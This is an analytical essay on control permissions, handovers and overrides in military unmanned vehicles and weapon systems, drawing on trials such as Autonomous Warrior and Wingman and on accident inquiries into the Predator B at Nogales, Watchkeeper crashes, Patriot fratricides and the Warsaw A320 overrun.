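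Only seven specialists gave ratings. Even if they were a random sample of suitable operators, agreement by six of the seven would be consistent with anything from about 42% to nearly 100% of such operators agreeing. The specialists' trust in the system varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to the system's immaturity or to the specialists' limited understanding of it. One specialist said operators would need more practice to learn its nuances.

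Gaetjens and colleagues make the bolder claim that the trial showed the potential for one AIM operator to replace 68 people. They reason that an unmanned vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so 17 vehicles would need 68. This seems much too generous, because the 11 simulated vehicles did not need anyone to launch, recover or repair them. Gaetjens and colleagues also say that a human sensor operator still monitors the vehicles' video and passes on what matters, a job they expect software to take over in future. A fair count would include everyone needed to keep the vehicles working and use their video.

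The trial's measures included the number of "plan monitor and/or COMPACT violations", but the published results omit the count, which could have been the most useful figure for designing permission limits. A total would also need a definition of a violation, because a plan that COMPACT blocks for crossing forbidden airspace could count as one even though the safeguard worked. An aircraft actually crossing the boundary is much more serious. A good report would list blocked plans and actual crossings separately, with the number of plans checked and whether a person or the software had proposed each one.

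A low count might also mean only that there were few rules to break. At Autonomous Warrior, COMPACT's rules covered keeping aircraft apart, managing airspace and relaying communications. They were not meant to cover everything a ship's orders would restrict.

AIM also limited the operator through its list of plays. An operator facing an unusual problem might think of a good solution that no play could produce, and writing a new play would probably take too long. The list can thus work like a permission limit that no commander approved. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether it would then be fair to blame the operator for a poor result. Blame would be fairer if the operator could at least pass the problem to somebody with direct control of the vehicle.

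Limits on the software can have unwelcome effects too. In another hypothetical case, a tired operator has already assigned vehicles to unimportant tasks when urgent ones arrive. The system takes over allocation but may not reassign any vehicle the operator has assigned. This rule is a reasonable way to stop a machine from undoing human decisions, but here it leaves the system with vehicles that are less and less suited to the urgent work, and several missions fail. A better rule might let the system request a particular vehicle back, or let the operator mark some assignments as safe to change.

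### Nine steps to release a weapon

AIM also included the Authority Pathway, a tool that took the operator through the nine steps required to engage a target and release a weapon. One step, "Target engagement authorised", required approval from the Tasking Authority (command). The operator could prepare the engagement but could not give that approval. Gaetjens and colleagues say this meant that a human judged whether the attack complied with the law of armed conflict, and that there was a clear path for accountability.

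In theory, this divides the work well. The operator knows what the vehicles are doing, while the commander is responsible for the decision to use force. If the operator picks the wrong target, a second person has a chance to notice.

Operators reported that when several engagements were under way, they couldn't always tell which one the display referred to. At one point the Authority Pathway failed to update during an engagement. The system's narration software also gave details of an engagement that the Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. Any of these faults could lead a commander to approve one attack while the operator prepares another.

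AIM was a research system that nobody intended to deploy, so its faults are no surprise, but they suggest some requirements for a deployed system. Each approval should be tied to a particular target, weapon and vehicle, and should expire if the target changes or too much time passes. Both people should see the same description of what they are approving. If one program reports an approval that another has no record of, the weapon should stay locked until somebody resolves the difference.

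Completing every step of the Authority Pathway does not guarantee that the information behind a decision is true. In one of the hypothetical cases, a ground robot finds toys and children's books in a building, and the system classifies the people inside as probably children. Troops outside think they are enemy fighters but aren't sure. The commander trusts the system, which doesn't display a confidence level, and approves tear gas instead of lethal force. The people turn out to be fighters, and they attack the troops as they leave. The operator had used the pathway correctly. The system could just as easily have mistaken children for fighters, with worse consequences for the people in the building.

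AIM also had no alerts, and some operators missed important information as a result. Operators had no way to acknowledge a message, so an investigator reading the log could not tell whether an operator had seen a warning or been too busy to look. The frigate's log would have the same weakness if it recorded only what the policy manager displayed. An acknowledgement button would help, although a busy operator may press it without reading the message.

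The developers built AIM to show that fewer people could control more vehicles, and Gaetjens and colleagues say they did not directly consider who would be responsible for its decisions. The project also aimed to merge two levels of command, tactical and operational control, to speed up decisions. Merging them eliminates a request and a reply, but it can also remove someone who might have refused the request. Gaetjens and colleagues also ask whether someone doing the work of about 70 people should hold a higher rank. For weapons, I would worry less about rank than about whether that person has time to consider each decision.

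The Australian analysis was not fully independent. Shanahan helped write both the analysis and the trial results, and several of the experts interviewed had also helped write the results. One person did the work over about three months. Even so, the analysis is much more candid than most publicity about trials, and perhaps only insiders knew about some of the faults.

### Five people and an armed robot

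In October 2018, American crews at Fort Benning, Georgia, tried another way of dividing weapon control. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-person crew in one vehicle controlling a separate armed robotic vehicle.

One person drove the crewed vehicle and another operated its long-range sensor. A third drove the robot, a fourth was its gunner, and the commander authorised each engagement. The robot's software could detect possible targets, track the ones a person selected and keep the gun pointed at them, but the gunner had to pull the trigger. The commander and gunner both used video to identify targets.

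As with the Authority Pathway, one person approved the shot and another carried it out, but here the two sat in the same vehicle and could speak directly. That should make it easier to clear up a misunderstanding about the target, though the same poor picture could mislead them both. Schaefer and colleagues note that sensor and network delays make it harder to detect and engage targets remotely.

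Only two crews took part, one of soldiers and one of Marines, and a member of the engineering team drove the crewed vehicle for both. The crews had classroom lessons, simulator training and their first practice run on the same day. Over four days, each crew completed four runs without ammunition, one with blanks and two with live ammunition while stationary. The Marines taught combat skills and had all been deployed to war zones, and the soldiers were experienced scouts who had already passed the relevant gunnery test.

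The crews probably performed worse than they would have after a few months, because their training was short, but better than average crews would have, because they were experienced. With two crews, nobody can say which effect was larger. Both crews divided the roles the same way, so the exercise could help improve the training and displays but could not show whether five people was the right number or whether the commander should also be able to fire.

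### Control between ships and nations

Deciding who may do what becomes harder when a vehicle passes to another ship or country. Gaetjens and colleagues give the example of a drone that one country lends to an ally during a joint mission. The owner's rules of engagement still apply and bar the drone from operating in a neighbouring country. When the mission crosses that border, the ally's operator must either break the rules or leave troops without air support. Nobody checked for this conflict when the drone changed hands, and it is now too late to send another.

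To prevent this, the receiving control station needed to get the owner's restrictions and compare them with the places where the mission might go before it accepted the drone. A qualified operator and compatible equipment would not have been enough. If, for security reasons, the owner won't share all of its rules, it could at least provide a list of areas and tasks for which the drone must reject commands.

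In September 2019, MAPLE took part in REPMUS, a large exercise with unmanned vehicles in Portugal. Rands (2019) reports that naval and civilian staff worked in a shore-based operations centre modelled on a Type 23 frigate's, and that MAPLE incorporated a variety of unmanned vehicles. This was a useful step between a simulator and a warship, since the crew worked with real vehicles but did not also have to run a ship. The trial mainly tested connecting vehicles to one system. A handover between ships would also test whether both crews agree on who has control at each moment.

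A trial by Australia, Britain and the United States came closer to operating across national lines. According to GPS World, an officer authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out a simulated strike once the information had been verified. The officer did not need to fly the drone. An American official said the three countries wanted to be able to combine any of their data, software and vehicles. That would solve much of the technical problem, but each government would still have to decide whose officers may authorise what.

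In 2025, during the Talisman Sabre exercise, a team in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine Excalibur while it was in the water off Plymouth. This shows that the control station can be on the other side of the world from the vessel. Moving control to a distant room does not have to mean giving it to another navy, because a country's own staff can work in both places under the same orders.

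It is unclear how often ships or countries passed control of vehicles to one another in the exercises of 2025 and 2026. NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, took part in REPMUS again in 2025 and valued it as a chance for military operators to try new technology and give feedback. That October, the Royal Navy (2025) demonstrated new uncrewed boats that it plans to use both alongside its warships and on their own. If several warships are to share them, crews will need to practise handovers that go wrong, such as when the first ship has given up control but the second has not yet received it.

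## Accidents involving handover, override and automatic modes

A crew can lose an aircraft during a handover even when both consoles are in the same room and nobody disputes who should be in control. On 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection's Predator B drone crashed at night near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot moved between consoles. It came down within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody.

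### Two consoles at Nogales

The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. A contractor's pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent normally ran the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could fly the aircraft from the second. Each console had a condition lever, whose function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera.

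| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. According to the *Brief of Accident* (2007) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, the first console froze and the pilot told the agent that they needed to switch positions. The agent left the room. The pilot, who later admitted to being in a hurry, transferred control at 03:32:57 without using the checklist or moving the second console's lever forward, so the transfer shut off the engine's fuel.

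An engine warning appeared four seconds later, on a lower screen crowded with other information. The second console's main display wasn't showing engine data, because camera operators don't need it. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and decided the second console had frozen too.

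The crew switched off the ground radio terminal so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link procedure, which called for a climb. Without an engine, the aircraft could only glide, and it soon sank too low for the radio to reach it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, said the second console had been working all along. A restart should have been possible if the pilot had diagnosed the problem quickly.

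Customs and Border Protection had agreed to let the pilot fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The checklist required a pilot at each console and matching lever positions before control was switched. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. The training record showed no completed lessons on handing over control, either on the ground or in the air.

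A stricter written rule would probably also have failed, because nothing in the equipment enforced the existing ones. A check at transfer would have been more useful. After the accident, somebody proposed that the station should block a transfer of control while the lever positions did not match, but the NTSB could not assess the change because it had not received the design details. NATO's handover messages would not have detected the mistake, because the right person was taking control.

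When two consoles can exchange roles, their lever positions need to be checked before the switch, because a lever stays where the last user left it. A position that was a harmless camera setting becomes an engine command when the console changes roles. Giving the camera operator a console that could never fly the aircraft would remove this danger, but it would also remove the backup that the pilot needed when the first console froze.

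Refusing a transfer is also risky, because the first console may be unusable and the pilot may urgently need the second. At Nogales, a short refusal would probably have been safe, because the autopilot was holding height, speed and heading, and the pilot had time to push one lever forward. But if the lever on the second console had a broken sensor, a strict check could lock the pilot out indefinitely. Another design, which engineers in other industries call bumpless transfer, would leave the engine at its last setting until the pilot deliberately moved the lever through the matching position. The aircraft would have to supply that setting, since a frozen console may report the wrong one.

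The frigate's camera loan could produce a milder version of the same fault. If a physical zoom control on the watchkeeper's console has been left at maximum, the picture could jump to full zoom when the loan begins. To prevent this, the policy manager could ignore the control until the watchkeeper moves it.

A limit on what the aircraft could do automatically also contributed to the crash. The Predator B could normally restart its engine automatically, but only if the condition lever was in the running position. The restriction is sensible because a pilot who has shut down a burning engine doesn't want the software to restart it. At Nogales, the software could not distinguish the pilot's accidental shutdown from a deliberate one.

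Warnings had preceded the crash. In July 2004 the engine of a similar aircraft, operated by the US Coast Guard, stopped after its crew switched positions, but they restarted it. The Nogales station's log listed 16 console freezes in the four and a half months before the crash, and staff had come to treat them as routine. The technician had responded to the latest freeze by swapping the main processor cards between the consoles. The NTSB criticised this because it might move the fault to the backup rather than fix it.

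The NTSB asked Customs and Border Protection to have the manufacturer prevent accidental engine shutdowns and display warnings in order of urgency. It also wanted a backup pilot, or someone who could provide equivalent safety, to be readily available. Its letter mentions a later incident in November 2006, when a camera fault changed the pilot's view during a landing and the pilot steered another Predator B off the runway. This partly supports the ban on lending the frigate's camera near a landing, although nobody had borrowed the Predator's camera.

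### Watchkeeper's landing overrides

The British Army's Watchkeeper aircraft lands itself. The crew gives commands, but software moves the controls and abandons the approach if it detects any of about twenty problems. The crew can set it in advance to ignore some of these problems individually. A master override makes the aircraft continue landing despite any problem it detects, unless the crew aborts manually. The manufacturer recommended using the override when another circuit would put people at greater risk than an imperfect landing.

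On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew landing WK031 at West Wales Airport worried that the aircraft's laser altimeters would misread a wet runway. FlightGlobal reports that the crew first told the software to ignore a difference between height readings, then selected the master override, which the official inquiry said would "override every inherent safety abort mechanism".

The overrides also changed how the software detected a landing. Watchkeeper has no switch on its main wheels to show that they are on the ground, so the software checks for the combination of vertical acceleration and pitching that usually accompanies a touchdown. It normally starts checking only one metre above the runway, but with the laser altimeters disqualified, it started at 20 metres. WK031 made a movement in the air that resembled a touchdown, and the software registered a landing.

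According to International Business Times' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*, the inquiry found that the crew had not caused the accident and that the manufacturer had provided too little information about the override. The crew had permission to use the override and a reason to do so, but they seem not to have known that it could make the aircraft start trying to detect the ground while still well above it.

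A year later, on 2 November 2015, an Army crew lost another Watchkeeper at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) shows what each override removed. The cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The pilot and payload operator were on their first flight since finishing training, with an experienced captain behind them.

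At the start of each approach, the aircraft was about 110 metres up, too high for its laser altimeters to be relied on. The lasers reflected off the cloud just below and gave heights of less than a metre. The software did not compare these readings with the satellite height or the air pressure, and began checking for signs of touchdown. The aircraft then pitched down to join its descent path, a movement the software could register as the nose wheel dropping onto a runway.

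| Approach | Override in use | What the software detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Altitude deviation | Ground very close, but no touchdown | Automatic abort |
| Second | Altitude deviation | A touchdown and a bounce | Automatic abort |
| Third | Altitude deviation and master override | A touchdown, a bounce and a final landing | No abort |

The altitude deviation override was part of the normal procedure for landing in cloud. A known fault had swapped the controls for two overrides, so this one suppressed the warning that the ground was too close. Another protection was still active on the first two approaches. Once the software began checking for a touchdown, it abandoned the landing if the aircraft wasn't rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds. The crew saw only the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT".

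This time limit had no individual override, but the master override suppressed it along with everything else. On the third approach, the software registered the aircraft as on the ground when it was 325 feet up. The aircraft descended normally until it was about to flare for landing, at 23 feet. The software then went straight to the step that follows a landing, and pushed the nose down to give the front wheel more grip. The aircraft hit the ground at an angle of 35 degrees, just over 100 metres short of its planned touchdown point.

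The crew could still have pressed the manual abort button, but only about a second and a half passed between the command to push the nose down and the impact, and the aircraft was in fog. About a minute before the crash, a display had briefly shown "Air Jump", which meant that the software had registered a touchdown and a bounce. Someone who knew the landing software well might have recognised that this was impossible at more than 300 feet. The crew had the authority and perhaps the time to stop the landing, but they would first have had to work out what the message meant.

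The inquiry called the selection of the master override premature. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five, so the crew could have waited and asked for help. The captain felt under pressure to land, though the crew still had more than three hours of permitted duty time and could probably have got a later landing slot. Waiting for better weather might not have been enough, because conditions had improved only slightly an hour after the crash, and cloud at 200 feet could still have caused altimeter errors at 360 feet.

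A rule requiring a second person's approval might not have helped either. The authorising officer, who had approved the flight, was in the control station and discussed the problem with the crew. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) found that this officer had not put on a headset to discuss it fully and had no specific training in authorising Watchkeeper flights. The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and first heard of the landing problems when the aircraft crashed. By contrast, RAF Reaper crews routinely consulted their chain of command and industry when something unusual happened. The inquiry recommended training for authorising officers and a Watchkeeper qualification for supervisors.

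It also recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown or begin its post-landing actions while the aircraft was still flying. This was the most important repair, because training people to use the override sensibly would not have stopped the software from registering false landings. A narrower master override that left the 2.8-second limit active would also have helped. The third approach would then have ended like the first two, and the crew would have had hours to find out why they still couldn't land the aircraft.

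The repeated aborts probably encouraged the crew to choose the broadest override available. The software had twice aborted the landing with a message that did not make the reason clear, so the crew could reasonably suspect that the safeguard was faulty. Similarly, a watchkeeper on a frigate who keeps seeing unexplained refusals may start using emergency access routinely.

Two more Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017. Janes reports that the inquiries found problems with the flight-control system and cold-weather operation, so these accidents are weaker evidence about overrides. But the safety authority's former head criticised the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper".

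In June 2018, a crew at West Wales Airport lost WK050 by stopping an automatic action that was probably correct. The aircraft landed and veered off the runway. Its software had not detected the landing in time, so the aircraft began to take off for another attempt. The crew thought it was running out of control across the grass and cut the engine. By then the aircraft was climbing, and it glided over the airfield boundary into trees.

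Pilots need permission to cut the engine, and Watchkeeper has a dedicated key for it. Blocking that key whenever the software registers the aircraft as flying would probably have saved WK050. However, if the software missed a landing and the aircraft was moving across the grass towards someone, the same block would stop the crew from shutting the engine down. Watchkeeper's software was often wrong about where the ground was, so it would be hard to justify making the engine cut depend on it. Showing the crew promptly that a go-around had begun would have been safer.

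### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its operators can let it engage some kinds of target automatically, or require a person to approve each launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. All three people aboard died.

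The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system sent an identification signal and received no friendly reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes in use. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence.

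A stricter weapon control order would not necessarily have stopped the crew from firing, because even the strictest order allows self-defense. The decisive limit was the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which covered many kinds of missile from around the world and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq was thought to have would have been narrower, but could have missed a missile nobody knew Iraq had.

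Approval from headquarters would have depended on poor communications, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew had to contact headquarters through another battery. If the threat had been real, they might have died waiting for a reply. The board did conclude that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

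A pre-set automatic mode played a larger part in the second shooting. American investigators found that the Patriot system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the launchers were on standby, which prevented them from firing. An officer who saw what looked like an approaching missile ordered them to "ready" but did not order a launch. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

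Keeping the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, but it meant the automatic setting had no visible effect and was easy to forget. The lever at Nogales was dangerous for the same reason. A safer console would have displayed a warning that changing to "ready" would cause an immediate launch, and required the officer to confirm the change. In a genuine attack, this step might delay the launch by a second or two. Alternatively, the system could have reverted to manual approval whenever the launchers went to standby, though a crew that forgot to restore automatic mode could then fail to intercept a real missile.

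A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator involvement and control. That recommendation addresses the F/A-18 case well but the Tornado case less so, because the Tornado decision was made by people, who relied on a wrong classification and very little else. The task force also called for better identification and communications, which would have given that crew a reason to doubt the classification.

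### When a limit keeps control from the person who needs it

No published inquiry involving a military unmanned vehicle appears to attribute a loss to a rule that prevented someone who needed control from taking it. The Australian example of an aircraft that arrived too late because COMPACT kept it out of civilian airspace was hypothetical.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with a tailwind. The pilots tried to use reverse thrust, but the software blocked it until the landing gear on both sides had compressed. It also blocked the spoilers, the wing panels that help press an aircraft onto the runway. The aircraft had touched down on one side first, and the software did not register the landing until about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people.

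This was the reverse of the false landings in Watchkeeper, because the Airbus was on the ground while its software treated it as flying. The pilots could not override the limit. A looser limit would probably have shortened the landing run, but the limit also guarded against thrust reversers deploying in flight. This happened in 1991 on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, apparently because of a fault, and all 223 people aboard died.

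The Warsaw inquiry ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes and treated the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. This was fair, since the aircraft had landed fast and far down the runway, but as a result, a search of accident records for "pilot error" would find the case more easily than a search for harm from a software limit.

The newest inquiries add little, and it is unclear whether any published in 2025 or 2026 deals with a handover or override on a military unmanned vehicle. The AAIB, Britain's civil air accident investigator, examined the crash of a Tekever AR3 drone during a training flight at Aberporth in March 2025. The manufacturer thought a servo, one of the motors that move the control surfaces, had probably failed, but the recorder had stored the commands sent to the servos and not their actual positions. An investigator of a camera loan would have a similar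 problem if the ship's log recorded the command to return the camera but not where the camera then pointed.

### Accidents that nobody investigates

These inquiries are good evidence of how a permission can fail. Investigators can match the position of a lever to the state of a fuel valve to within a second, or find the line in a specification that let software treat an aircraft as landed while it was still in the air. They also recover details that a trial might miss, such as the agent leaving the room and the authorising officer not wearing a headset.

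Accident inquiries are poor evidence of how often a permission fails, because they don't count the flights on which an override let the aircraft land safely. The Watchkeeper inquiry noted that crews had come to see the cloud-landing procedure as normal, which suggests that it had worked before. A navy might keep the procedure and repair the software if it had worked 200 times, but the case for a ban would be stronger if it had worked only twice.

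Even when the total number of failures is known, the failure rate depends on what it is divided by. The Defense Science Board's task force said that Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion. Adding the two friendly aircraft they shot down makes 11 targets, about 18% of them friendly. But coalition aircraft flew around 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The first figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation, and the second to a pilot about to fly past a battery. Neither measures how many correct launches would have come too late under a stricter rule.

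Harm from refusing control is harder to count because it seldom leaves wreckage. Suppose the frigate's policy manager refuses a watchkeeper control of the camera, and a boat carrying weapons is mistaken for a fishing vessel. Nobody may ever learn about the weapons. If the boat attacks another ship the next day, investigators will probably start with that ship's lookouts and radar, and may not think to ask who wanted a camera 20 hours earlier.

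Reporting systems are unlikely to fill the gap. British military staff report air safety occurrences through an online system, which the *ASIMS User Manual* describes. A watchkeeper might well report a camera that swung away during a landing, but would be less likely to file an air safety report because the camera stayed where it was and the aircraft flew home safely. The delay might appear instead in an intelligence or operations report, where somebody reviewing flight permissions would not look.

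This bias affects some permissions more than others. An inquiry is certain if a watchkeeper flies the aircraft into the sea, but rare if the watchkeeper is refused permission to fly it. Accident records will therefore tend to make strict limits on flight and weapons look better than they are. Wrongly granting or refusing a camera loan usually loses only information, so both kinds of harm may go unrecorded.

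A navy could correct some of this by reviewing a random sample of refusals each month. For each refusal, a reviewer would check what the contact turned out to be, how long the watchkeeper waited for a view, and what the camera was doing at the time. The navy would need to review a sample of granted loans in the same way, or it would replace a bias towards strict limits with one towards loose limits. A contact that nobody identified should count as unknown, because counting it as harmless would hide the cases in which the refusal may have mattered most.
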